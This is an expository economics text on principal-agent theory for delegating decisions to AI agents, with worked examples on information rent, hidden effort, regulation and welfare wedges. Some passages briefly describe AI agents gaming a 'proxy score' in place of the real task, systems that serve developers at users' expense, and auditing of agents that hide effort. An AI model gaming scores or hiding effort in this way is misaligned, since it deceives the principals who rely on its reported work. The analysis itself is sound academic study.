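# Delegating to AI Agents under Asymmetric Information: The Principal's Optimum and the Social Optimum

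## Principals, agents and three benchmarks for judging delegation

In delegation, one party, the *principal*, hands a decision to another, the *agent*, and sets the terms on which the agent makes it. Landlords delegate to tenants, clients to lawyers and shareholders to managers, and firms now delegate to AI systems. The agent usually knows things the principal does not, which is often why the principal delegates. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what terms a principal will choose when the agent knows more. The terms that are best for the principal need not be best for everyone the decision affects.

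The German insurer Allianz lets software settle many of its small claims. A pet owner uploads an invoice, a text-recognition program extracts the details, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to a human expert. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 went through without human handling. In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents to process claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts, but an employee decides on the payment. According to its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, then give the employee a summary.

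Allianz is the principal in both countries, the software is the agent, and the rule about which claims need a person is part of the terms. The agent's *private information* is whatever it knows that the principal cannot observe, such as the contents of thousands of files that no employee reads. *Hidden effort* is an action by the agent that the principal can neither observe nor write into a contract, such as how thoroughly the software works through each file. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, name two ingredients of the incentive problem, conflicting objectives and dispersed information. The problem arises only when both are present, because a principal who could see everything could write a contract that controlled the agent completely, and an agent with the principal's own aims would use its knowledge as the principal would.

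*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even with full access to an AI agent's internal states, a principal cannot reliably infer from them what the agent is aiming at. An agent need not have intentions in any deep sense. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), on personal AI agents, does not use the concept of goals at all. It treats the agent as a function from context to recommendations and tests only whether the recommended prices rise when the user appears wealthy.

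### Three benchmarks

The *first best* is the outcome that would have the highest total welfare if everyone's information were known. It is a demanding standard, because in most cases nobody has all that information. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, therefore separated concepts of efficiency that recognise incentive constraints from those that do not. Incentive constraints arise because informed people reveal what they know only when it suits them. The *constrained social optimum* is the outcome with the highest total welfare that a planner could reach under these constraints, with no more information than the principal has. The *principal's optimum* is the set of terms that gives the principal the highest expected payoff.

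The planner and the principal choose from the same set of feasible arrangements and differ only in what they maximise. This is what makes the comparison a clean one. Write F, C and P for total welfare at the first best, the constrained social optimum and the principal's optimum. Then

F − P = (F − C) + (C − P).

The term F − C is the *information loss* and C − P is the *welfare wedge*.

An invented insurer has 1,000 claims, all of which an AI agent could settle. A review by an employee costs €10 and always produces the right decision. A wrong decision costs the customer €100 in time and worry, and costs the insurer €25 in complaints and lost business. The agent errs on 1% of the 800 routine claims, 20% of the 150 unusual ones and 50% of the 50 complex ones. The agent's processing contains information about which claims it is getting wrong, but neither the insurer nor a planner can extract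 it.

With full information, one would review only the 63 claims that were going wrong. A planner who sees only the type of claim compares the €10 cost of a review with the expected cost of an error to both parties, which is €1.25 for a routine claim, €25 for an unusual one and €62.50 for a complex one. The planner therefore sends the unusual and complex claims to review. The insurer compares the €10 with its own expected cost (€0.25, €5 and €12.50) and reviews only the complex claims.

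| | Claims reviewed | Cost of review | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 63 | €630 | €0 | €630 |
| Constrained social optimum | 200 | €2,000 | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Principal's optimum | 50 | €500 | €4,750 | €5,250 |

The insurer's rule falls €4,620 short of the first best. Of this, €2,370 is information loss, which would remain no matter who wrote the rule. The other €2,250 is the welfare wedge, which exists only because the insurer counts its own €25 and leaves out the customer's €100. Better monitoring of the agent would reduce the information loss, but closing the wedge requires changing who sets the rule or what the insurer must pay for when the rule goes wrong.

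The split between information loss and welfare wedge can be quite different. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a principal who pays an agent a share of the value of its output but cannot see which language model the agent uses or how many tokens (units of text) it spends on a task. A 100% share would achieve the first best, because the agent would weigh the full value of quality against the full cost of computing. The principal will not offer that share, because the principal would keep nothing. If a planner may impose any share, and a euro counts the same whoever receives it, the information loss in this model is zero and the whole shortfall from the first best is welfare wedge.

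Economists usually use *agency cost* to mean the loss that the principal suffers when the agent departs from the principal's interests, which is not quite the same as either part. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) measures a welfare gap of this sort for AI delegates, as the divergence between what the delegate optimises and its principal's welfare. A perfectly obedient agent has no agency cost on this measure, but it can still do a great deal of damage to other people.

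The *marginal wedge* is the social return minus the private return on one more unit of whatever the principal chooses, measured at the principal's chosen level. Sending one more unusual claim to review would cost the invented insurer €10 and save it €5, a private return of minus €5. The social return is €25 less €10, or €15. The marginal wedge is therefore €20, which is the customer's expected loss from an unreviewed claim. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a whole market and splits the same kind of gap, for firms' investment in AI capacity, into three terms.

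A marginal wedge shows the direction of the principal's error but not the size of the loss. Estimating it requires knowing only the returns near the principal's choice. If that choice is continuous and the marginal social return falls at a constant rate k, a marginal wedge of m implies a welfare wedge of m²/(2k). Halving m then removes three quarters of the loss, and even a large m does little harm if the marginal social return falls steeply enough.

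### Where a wedge comes from

Theory gives three sources of the gap between the principal's optimum and the social optimum. One is *information rent*, the payoff an agent gets beyond the minimum it would accept, because it has private information. Laffont and Martimort write the principal's objective as the expected total value of the trade minus the agent's expected rent, so a principal will give up some of that value to reduce the rent.

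A wedge can also come from a conflict over *discretion*, the range of actions that the principal lets the agent choose from. Korinek and Balwit stress that an agent needs some freedom to use its better knowledge, but that freedom also lets it do damage when its aims are wrong. The agent's *bias* is the distance between the action it prefers and the action the principal prefers in the same circumstances. A principal who fears bias will narrow the range, as Allianz does in Australia by sending potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. The principal sets these limits according to its own payoff, and someone who also counted the agent's payoff, or the customer's, might well set them differently.

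The remaining source is *external harm*, a cost of the agent's action that falls on people outside the arrangement. The €100 in the invented case is external only to the extent that customers cannot see it or cannot respond to it. If buyers could see error rates before they took out a policy, they would pay less for careless handling, and the insurer would bear the harm through lower premiums.

### Whose payoff counts

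All of these magnitudes depend on *welfare weights*, which are how much a unit of each party's payoff counts in total welfare. If only the principal's payoff counts, the principal's optimum is the social optimum and there is no wedge. In the example of the invented insurer, the wedge is also zero if the customer has less than a quarter of the insurer's weight, because a planner would then send the same claims to review as the insurer does. Above a quarter, the wedge grows by €30 for each additional hundredth of weight and reaches €2,250 when the weights are equal.

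The treatment of rent depends just as much on this choice. Laffont and Martimort observe that a planner who weighed the principal and the agent equally would care only about the total value of the trade, not who received the rent. Such a planner would regard any value the principal gives up to reduce the agent's rent as pure waste. A planner who gave the agent no weight would value the reduction in rent as much as the principal does.

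Giving everyone's utility equal weight is a convention, and it is convenient because payments between the parties then cancel out. Korinek and Balwit compare this utilitarian sum with the Rawlsian rule, under which only the worst-off person's utility counts. They also cite economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking, unless one person dictates it. A partial ranking is still possible, covering the choices on which most people agree. Where society has no settled preference, the size of the wedge is undefined.

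A real loss to one party is not enough to establish a wedge. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations with competing AI systems, where one gains market share at the other's expense. The loser may suffer badly, but social norms permit competition that is lawful and benefits consumers.

### Chains of principals, and who keeps the rent

Most AI agents reach their users through more than one company. The insurer Allianz, for example, has a partnership with the developer Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) reports on a comparable arrangement, in which the American insurer Travelers used OpenAI's models to build an assistant that takes calls from customers with damaged cars. OpenAI shaped the underlying model, Travelers decides what the assistant may do, and the caller relies on it. Travelers has said that the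 assistant can help customers make an informed decision about whether to file a claim. The caller and the insurer may have opposite interests in that decision, and the insurer sets the assistant's terms.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists the user, the designer, the company and the people whom the system affects as possible principals. Including the last group, however, blurs the distinction between people who set the terms of a delegation and people who are only subject to them. It is simpler to identify a principal for each link in the chain of delegation, as whoever hands over the decision and sets its terms. Travelers is then the principal of its assistant, while OpenAI is the principal for whatever it decided in training and in its conditions of use. The callers set no terms, so they are not principals, but their interests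 count through the welfare weights. A user who instructs a personal shopping agent is a principal, though the agent often answers to a developer as well. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses this relation between developer and user, and systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense.

It is harder to say who receives the rent when the agent is an AI than when it is a human. There are at least three possible recipients, one of which is the vendor. Sreenivas and Larson assume that agents in future markets will have their own economic identities, and in their model the agent keeps its share of the output minus its computing costs. If the agent belongs to a company, the rent is ordinary income to the company's owners, and the standard theory applies with little change.

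The rent may also go to no one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas a developer can in principle design an AI agent's reward so that it does not shirk. They add that the goals of today's systems are opaque, so a firm that runs its own agent may still lose from doing so. In Pinter's model, the agent diverts computing capacity to a "proxy score", an apparent success such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The firm's owner does not value this score. If no one else does either, the diversion is a loss rather than a transfer. A principal who tries to reduce it is then doing what a planner would do, and the part of the wedge that comes from economising on rent disappears.

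The last possibility is that the AI system itself receives the rent. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood, which would let them own assets that a court could seize to pay damages. But an AI system would have a claim to weight in total welfare only if it had interests, and owning assets does not establish that, since corporations own them too. In *Post-AGI Economies*, the standard of efficiency matches the usual economic one only if rights are the same across the alternatives and no artificial system counts as a subject of welfare.

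### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit brought the contrast between the two optima into the study of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we want. They define *direct alignment* as a system pursuing goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. *Social alignment* requires goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

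Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted writes a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program uses names and addresses that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wants but harms society.

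Direct alignment is judged by the operator's payoff, as the principal's optimum is, and social alignment is judged by everyone's. The match is not exact, because alignment is a property of a system's goals, whereas the optima concern the terms of delegation. A principal may sensibly accept a badly aligned agent if correcting it would cost more than it was worth. Korinek and Balwit's benchmark of *ideal* social alignment also assumes a society that has complete preferences and that itself creates, operates and fully controls the system. This is closer to the first best than to what a planner with limited information could achieve. They also treat the "operator" as a single entity that creates, runs and controls the system, although they acknowledge that these may be separate parties, as they are at Travelers.

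Perfect direct alignment would end the conflict between principal and agent, along with the dispute over discretion and any rent that the agent's own aims had made necessary. It would leave external harm unchanged or increase it, because an obedient agent carries out harmful instructions as faithfully as harmless ones. Jonker (2023) uses the term social alignment for this concern with the effects of even well-aligned systems, and argues that AI safety research has neglected it. One reason, according to Korinek and Balwit, is that a system's creator mainly aims to get the outcomes he wants, and social alignment may be an afterthought.

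## Theory with payments: why a principal gives up total value to pay less rent

Private information prevents a principal and an agent from agreeing on whatever creates the most value, even when they can use payments to divide it. Laffont and Martimort show why in a model with one buyer, the principal, and one supplier, the agent. The buyer values q units of a good at S(q), and each further unit is worth less than the one before. The supplier's cost per unit is either low, θ₁, or high, θ₂. The supplier knows which, but the buyer knows only the probability ν that it is low. The buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a court enforces the resulting contract.

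Suppose that S(q) = 10q − q²/2 and that the unit cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability. One more unit is worth 10 − q, so total surplus (the value of the goods minus the cost of making them) is highest where 10 − q equals the unit cost. At that point, a low-cost agent makes 8 units, for a surplus of 32, and a high-cost agent makes 6, for a surplus of 18. The average surplus is 25. A principal who could see the cost would pay exactly the cost of production, 16 for the 8 units or 24 for the 6, and keep all the surplus.

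### How the rent arises

If the principal cannot see the agent's cost and offers both of these contracts, every agent picks the one for 6 units. A low-cost agent earns nothing by supplying 8 units for 16, but it earns 12 by claiming to have high costs, because it then receives 24 for 6 units that cost it 12 to make.

To prevent this, the principal needs a menu from which each type of agent willingly picks the contract meant for it. Write q₁ and t₁ for the output and payment meant for the low-cost agent, and q₂ and t₂ for those meant for the high-cost agent. Neither type will sign at a loss, which gives two participation constraints:

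t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ 0 and t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ 0.

Neither type may prefer the other's contract, which gives two incentive constraints:

t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ t₂ − θ₁q₂ and t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ t₁ − θ₂q₁.

The size of the rent follows from rewriting what a low-cost agent would earn by claiming high costs:

t₂ − θ₁q₂ = (t₂ − θ₂q₂) + (θ₂ − θ₁)q₂.

The bracket (t₂ − θ₂q₂) is the high-cost agent's profit, which the principal can reduce to zero but no further. That leaves the cost gap multiplied by the high-cost agent's output. The low-cost agent must earn at least this much from its own contract, or it will misreport, and the principal has no reason to pay more. If the high-cost agent is to make 6 units, the rent is 2 × 6 = 12, so the low-cost agent receives 28 for its 8 units instead of the 16 they cost it. The high-cost agent won't imitate the low-cost agent, because making 8 units would cost it 32, more than the 28 it would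 receive.

A more elaborate contract, with more options or several rounds of negotiation, would not help. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a menu from which agents choose truthfully can reproduce any equilibrium of any other arrangement, a result called the revelation principle. It applies to both the principal and a planner, so the comparison between them covers every contract that either could write.

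### The principal's cut

With the rent at this minimum, the principal's expected payoff (total surplus minus rent) is:

ν[S(q₁) − θ₁q₁] + (1 − ν)[S(q₂) − θ₂q₂] − ν(θ₂ − θ₁)q₂.

The low-cost agent's output does not affect the rent, so the principal leaves it at the efficient 8 units. The high-cost agent's output does. Reducing it from 6 units to 5 sacrifices 0.25 of surplus on average and saves 1 of rent on average. Reducing it from 5 to 4 sacrifices 0.75 and again saves 1. A further unit would sacrifice 1.25 to save 1, so the principal stops at 4. In general, the principal stops where the value of the last unit, S′(q₂), satisfies

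S′(q₂) = θ₂ + [ν/(1 − ν)](θ₂ − θ₁).

In the example, the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, although the unit costs only 4 to make. Laffont and Martimort treat the extra 2 as an information cost, which the principal adds to the production cost.

| | Efficient menu | Principal's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost agent | 8 units for 28 | 8 units for 24 |
| High-cost agent | 6 units for 24 | 4 units for 16 |
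| Expected total surplus | 25 | 24 |
| Agent's expected rent | 6 | 4 |
| Principal's expected payoff | 19 | 20 |

A planner who gives both parties equal weight chooses, in Laffont and Martimort's words, "without any concern for the distribution of information rents". The planner can therefore offer the efficient menu without knowing the agent's cost. Welfare is then 25, the same as with full information, so the information loss is zero. Welfare at the principal's optimum is 24, so the welfare wedge is 1.

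The marginal wedge gives the same loss. At the principal's choice of 4 units, one more unit from the high-cost agent has an expected social return of 1 and a private return of zero, so the wedge is m = 1. The social return falls by k = 0.5 with each extra unit, so the loss is m²/(2k) = 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.

Laffont and Martimort nevertheless write that inefficiencies of this kind "do not call for any public policy motivated by efficiency", because they judge efficiency by a standard other than the sum of payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls an arrangement *incentive efficient* if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs, subject to the incentive constraints. The principal's optimum meets this standard with a weight of zero on the agent, and the efficient menu meets it with equal weights. Moving from the principal's optimum to the efficient menu raises the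 agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the principal's by 1. The agent cannot compensate the principal out of its gain, because only a low-cost agent gains, and it would avoid any charge on low-cost agents by claiming high costs. The wedge of 1 is therefore a loss in the sum of payoffs, but someone who accepts only changes that leave nobody worse off has no reason to count it.

How much is lost depends heavily on the odds. With even chances the wedge is 4% of the efficient surplus. If only a quarter of agents have low costs, it is under 1%, because the principal would sacrifice output often to save rent rarely. It peaks at about 16% when three quarters of agents have low costs. From that point on, the principal buys nothing at all from a high-cost agent. As long as the principal still buys from both types, the wedge also grows with the square of the cost gap, so doubling the agent's informational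 advantage quadruples the loss. (Estimates from regulated industries come later.)

### Regulators and the weight on profit

In Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), the principal is a public regulator and the agent is a monopoly that knows its own costs. The regulator sets the monopoly's price and subsidy to maximise consumers' surplus plus α times the firm's profit, where α is a welfare weight between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, suggest that α might be below 1 because shareholders may be richer than consumers or may live outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

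With two cost levels, the only change to the earlier rule is that (1 − α) multiplies the information cost. Most of the literature lets the cost θ take any value in a range. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, set out the terms of the pricing rule for this case, which without their ban on subsidies becomes

p(θ) = θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ).

The first term is the cost of producing one more unit. F(θ) is the probability that the firm's cost is below θ. Every such firm could claim a cost of θ, so asking a firm with cost θ for more output raises the rent of all of them. The density f(θ) measures how likely the cost is to be at θ, the only case in which the firm makes the extra output. The ratio F(θ)/f(θ) is therefore the extra rent per extra unit of output. Each unit of rent takes one unit from consumers and adds α to welfare through the firm, a net loss of 1 − α.

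Amador and Bagwell (2013) note in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers* that, under a standard condition on the distribution, a regulator who favours consumers sets a price above cost for every firm except the lowest-cost one. No firm is more efficient than the lowest-cost firm, so its output creates no rent for others. If costs in the running example are spread evenly between 2 and 4, then F(θ)/f(θ) = θ − 2. A principal with α = 0 buys 8 units at a cost of 2 and only 4 units at a cost of 4, as before, but now also cuts output at every cost in between. The wedge at equal weights is two thirds, or just under 3% of the efficient surplus.

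Making the principal a public regulator does not by itself close the wedge. In the two-cost example, a principal who gives the agent's rent a weight of α buys 4 + 2α units from a high-cost agent. If society's weight is β, the wedge is (β − α)². A regulator with α = 0.5 in a society that weighs everyone equally (β = 1) causes a quarter of the loss that a purely self-interested buyer would. A regulator who cared more about consumers than society does would also create a wedge, even though it acted out of concern for the public.

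When α = 1, the information cost drops out and the price equals the cost of production. *A Decentralized Method for Utility Regulation* (Loeb and Magat, 1979) had already proposed a scheme that produces this price. The firm sets its own price, and the regulator pays it a subsidy equal to the consumer surplus at that price. The firm then receives the total surplus as profit, so the most profitable price is also the efficient one. The regulator needs to know what the good is worth to consumers but not the firm's costs.

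The drawback is that the firm keeps the entire surplus. Loeb and Magat suggest that the regulator recover the subsidy with a lump-sum tax, or sell the franchise by competitive bidding. In the running example, the principal can give the agent the full value S(q) in return for a fixed fee. The fee cannot exceed 18, or a high-cost agent would refuse. The principal then gets 18, which is less than the 19 from the efficient menu, because the single fee leaves a low-cost agent with 14 instead of 12. The result also requires that subsidies be allowed. Wei and Zou find that banning them adds a distortion that remains even at α = 1. Such a ban is an intermediate step towards delegation with no payments.

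### What happens when the assumptions change

The agent in the example knows its cost before it signs. Laffont and Martimort show that if the parties sign before the agent learns its cost, and the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can obtain the first best and pay no expected rent. The principal could promise to pay 22 for 8 units and 18 for 6. The agent then gains 6 if its cost turns out low and loses 6 if it turns out high, so it breaks even on average and has nothing to gain from misreporting. The principal's payoff is 25, and its optimum coincides with the social optimum.

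This solution requires the agent to honour the contract even when it loses money. If the agent can walk away once it learns that its costs are high, the old participation constraint applies again, and the principal again cuts output. A risk-averse agent would also demand a premium for bearing risk, and the principal would again reduce the high-cost output to limit that risk. A planner might well do the same. If a fixed fee can shift gains between the principal and the agent without changing the agent's attitude to risk, the planner and the principal face the same trade-off between output and insurance, so the cut is information loss rather than wedge.

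The principal must also be able to keep a promise. Once an agent has picked the 4-unit contract, the principal knows that the agent's cost is high, and both could gain by raising output to 6. But a low-cost agent who foresaw this would claim high costs and wait for the better deal, which would push its rent back up from 8 to 12. The principal's optimum therefore depends on a commitment to forgo a surplus of 2. Laffont and Martimort point out that this is easier when the agent chooses an output from the menu and the relationship then ends, because there is no time to renegotiate.

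Some kinds of private information produce no rent. Armstrong and Sappington describe a case where a firm with low running costs has high fixed costs, as one with an expensive modern plant might. Such a firm cannot exaggerate its running costs without also understating its fixed costs. In the running example, if the difference in fixed costs is between 12 and 16, the firm gains nothing by misreporting its costs, and the principal gets the efficient outputs without paying any rent. They also show that a firm with private knowledge of demand need not earn a rent if the cost of each further unit is constant or rising.

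Public money costs taxpayers more than the amount raised, because taxes discourage productive activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate by Laffont that a unit of tax revenue costs taxpayers about 1.3 in developed countries and well over 2 in poorer ones. Suppose a government agency buys the good in the example at a tax cost of 1.3. Even a planner with equal weights now has a reason to limit rent, since each unit of rent costs taxpayers 1.3 and is worth only 1 to the agent. With full information, this planner would buy 4.8 units from a high-cost agent, and without it 4.2. An agency that ignored the agent's payoff would buy 2.2. The information loss rises from zero to 1.35, but the wedge stays at exactly 1, because the tax cost gives the planner and the agency the same additional reason to limit rent.

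The assumption that the principal knows the odds is the hardest to defend. Suppose the principal thinks that three quarters of agents have low costs when only half do. The principal will then buy nothing from high-cost agents, and both total surplus and the principal's payoff will fall to 16. The efficient menu does not depend on the odds, so a planner who weights the principal and agent equally could not make this mistake.

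In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2025) study a regulator who assigns no probabilities to the firm's costs or the demand for its product, and knows only the highest value v that any consumer could place on a unit. The regulator chooses the policy that minimizes worst-case *regret*, where regret is the shortfall from what full information would have allowed. They show that regret equals the surplus lost through inefficient production plus (1 − α) times the firm's profit. Baron and Myerson's regulator trades off the same two losses.

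A price cap of k illustrates the dilemma. Suppose that total demand is one unit and every consumer values the good at v. If production is free, the firm charges k and serves everyone, and regret is (1 − α)k. If the firm instead has a fixed cost of k, it may choose not to produce, and regret is then v − k. The two regrets are equal when k = v/(2 − α). For a regulator who gives profit no weight, the best policy is a cap of v/2, with a worst-case regret of v/2.

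At α = 1, the best policy is instead for the regulator to top up the firm's revenue to v per unit, up to a limit on the total subsidy. Worst-case regret is still about 0.21v. Loeb and Magat's scheme would have brought it to zero, but that scheme pays the firm what its output is worth to consumers, which this regulator does not know. The regulator therefore risks underproduction if it pays too little and overproduction if it pays too much. Efficiency at α = 1 thus requires the principal to know the value of the agent's output, though not the agent's costs. Expected welfare is also undefined without probabilities, so one can compare worst cases but cannot compute a wedge like those in the table.

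### An agent whose rent counts for nothing

A welfare weight of zero is hard to defend when the agent is a person or a company with human owners, but it is reasonable for some AI agents. Suppose a principal pays for an agent's computing time, and only the agent knows whether each unit of output takes 2 hours or 4. When it takes 2, the agent spends the spare hours on a score that nobody values, like the one in Pinter's model. Since that rent is pure waste, a planner cuts output from 6 units to 4, as the principal does, and this gap between their choices disappears.

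The running example shows what happens to the losses as the weight on the rent changes. The first best is 25 in every row.

| Weight on the agent's rent | High-cost output the planner wants | Welfare at the planner's choice | Welfare at the principal's optimum | Information loss | Welfare wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 22.25 | 22 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 |

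With no weight on the rent, the wedge is zero, but the principal's optimum falls 5 short of the first best, compared with 1 at equal weights. Of that 5, 1 is the surplus lost from the missing output and 4 is the rent, which no longer benefits anyone. If a vendor can sell the spare computing time, the bottom row of the table applies instead.

Better information can recover some of the loss. Laffont and Martimort show that the principal can eliminate the rent by auditing the agent afterwards, even if the audit is only slightly better than chance. Suppose the audit is right 75% of the time. The principal pays an agent who reports high costs a bonus of 6 if the audit agrees, and fines it 18 if the audit disagrees. An honest high-cost agent breaks even on average, and a low-cost agent gains nothing by lying. But a less accurate audit requires a larger fine. At 55% accuracy the fine is 66, more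 than three times the entire surplus from trading with a high-cost agent. An AI agent with no assets cannot pay such a fine, and it cannot give up computing time instead if it needs all of it to finish the task.

A principal can also test the agent before making an offer, which requires no fines. Suppose this test, too, is right three times in four. If it indicates low costs, the principal refuses to buy from an agent who claims high costs. If it indicates high costs, the principal buys 5⅓ units from such an agent instead of 4. The principal's expected payoff rises from 20 to 21.3. When the rent has no weight, society gains too, and the shortfall from the first best drops from 5 to 3.7. When the rent has full weight, the same test lowers total surplus from 24 to 22.7 and more than doubles the wedge, because the principal uses it to save rent by turning away high-cost agents whose work would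 have been worth buying.

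## Theory of hidden effort, and how large the loss can be

An agent can earn a rent even when everyone knows its costs, provided the principal cannot see how hard it works. Suppose a company pays an AI vendor to find a fault in its software. The vendor decides how much computing time to use, and the company learns only whether the vendor found the fault. More computing makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a failure may be bad luck. Laffont and Martimort point out that the problem depends on luck. If effort determined the result exactly, the principal could infer the effort from the result and write it into the contract.

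### An agent with nothing to lose

The vendor's effort, e, is measured by the probability of success. Effort costs the vendor e²/2, and success is worth V to the company, where V is at most 1. Expected total surplus is eV − e²/2. Per unit, additional effort adds V to the expected value and e to the cost, so the efficient effort is V and the efficient surplus is V²/2.

Laffont and Martimort take an agent that is neutral towards risk but has no wealth, so the principal cannot fine it for failing. The principal's best contract then pays nothing for failure and a bonus b for success. The agent maximises eb − e²/2, which means choosing e = b. To get an effort of e, the principal must therefore offer a bonus of e, and it pays that bonus with probability e. Its expected payoff is

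e(V − e),

which is highest at e = V/2. The principal stops at half the efficient effort because a larger bonus also raises what it pays for successes that a smaller bonus would have bought. More effort costs the agent e at the margin but costs the principal 2e.

For V = 0.8, the possible bonuses include these:

| Bonus for success | Effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
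| 0.8 (efficient) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 (principal's optimum) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

For any value of V, the principal's optimum yields three quarters of the efficient surplus. The principal gets half of the efficient surplus, the agent gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost.

A planner who weighs both parties equally can set the bonus at V without seeing the agent's effort, so the information loss is zero and the welfare wedge accounts for the whole missing quarter of the surplus. This efficient bonus leaves the principal with nothing, but a smaller increase achieves most of the gain. Raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.6 removes three quarters of the wedge and reduces the principal's payoff by a quarter. If the planner gives the agent's payoff a weight of α, the planner's preferred effort is V/(2 − α). At α = 0 this is the principal's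 choice, so there is no wedge, as with hidden costs.

The result changes if the vendor has money to lose. A vendor that can afford to lose 0.32 could pay the company that sum in advance and receive the full 0.8 for success. It would then choose the efficient effort and break even on average, and the company would get the whole surplus. But if the vendor can lose no more than 0.08, the company takes whatever the vendor can lose as a fee and still offers a bonus of 0.4, so the fee moves rent from the vendor to the company without changing effort. Effort starts to rise only when the vendor can lose more than 0.08, and it reaches 0.6 when the vendor can lose 0.18.

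The agent's wealth does not solve the problem if the agent is risk-averse. Laffont and Martimort show that with two effort levels, the principal induces the higher one less often than it would with full information. With three levels, the principal may induce too much effort. A bonus large enough to stop the agent from idling can also make it prefer the highest level to the middle one, in which case no contract produces the middle level, even if that level is the most efficient. A planner who could not see effort would face the same obstacle, so missing the middle level counts as information loss, not as part of the wedge.

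### When AI makes low effort easier

Inducing effort is expensive when an agent has a good chance of succeeding without it. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) uses this fact to study what happens to employees when AI makes their work easier. The principal is a firm, and the agent is a human worker who uses AI as a tool. High effort always produces output worth y, while low effort produces it with probability q and otherwise produces nothing. The firm cannot observe effort or pay a negative wage.

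Write c_H and c_L for the worker's costs of high and low effort. A worker who receives w for success and nothing for failure chooses high effort only if w − c_H ≥ qw − c_L, or

w ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q).

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI lowers the costs of both high and low effort, but lowers the cost of low effort, c_L, by more. A writing tool may produce a passable report in seconds but help much less with getting every claim right. The gap between the costs then widens, so the firm must pay more to get high effort, even though high effort has become easier.

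Suppose y = 10, q = 0.5, and a worker without this job would get zero. AI reduces the cost of high effort from 4 to 3.5 and the cost of low effort from 1.5 to 0.5.

| | Good job before AI | Good job with AI | Bad job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's effort | High | High | Low |
| Wage | 5 for success | 6 for success | 0.5 in all cases |
| Firm's profit | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Worker's payoff | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
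| Total surplus | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Before AI, the firm offers the good job, because a bad one would earn it only 3.5. With AI, the bad job is more profitable, so the firm offers that instead. AI raises the potential surplus from 6 to 6.5, but the actual surplus falls to 4.5. The welfare wedge therefore grows from zero to 2, and both the worker and the firm are worse off than before.

A firm in this position would rather keep AI out, but Fahn and colleagues argue that it often cannot. They cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. In the example, a worker who quietly uses AI at the old wage of 5 gets 1.5 from high effort and 2 from low effort. The worker therefore chooses low effort, the firm's profit drops to 2.5, and it redesigns the job in response.

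The damage depends on what else the worker could do. If the worker's alternative were worth slightly more than 0.5, the firm would have to pay more for the bad job and would go back to offering the good one. Support for people without work can therefore raise total surplus as well as redistribute it. Fahn and colleagues also apply the model to a labour market where firms and workers must search for each other. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer vacancies, workers' alternatives get worse, and more firms switch to bad jobs. Total employment can also fall.

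All of this depends on AI reducing the cost of low effort more than the cost of high effort. Part of the support for this assumption comes from studies of writing and customer support, where AI raised the productivity of weaker workers most. That is suggestive, but a gain for weaker workers is not the same as a saving on low effort. A tool that mainly reduced the cost of careful work, for instance by finding errors, would narrow the gap between the two costs and make good jobs easier to sustain.

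### Worst cases

The loss in the vendor example is a quarter of the surplus because of the shape of the cost function, and other shapes give different losses. Much of the work on worst cases is about a seller who names a price to a buyer with a privately known value v, but the same mathematics applies to delegation. If a principal gains H from a task that costs the agent H − v, then offering the agent H − p to do it is equivalent to charging the buyer a price of p.

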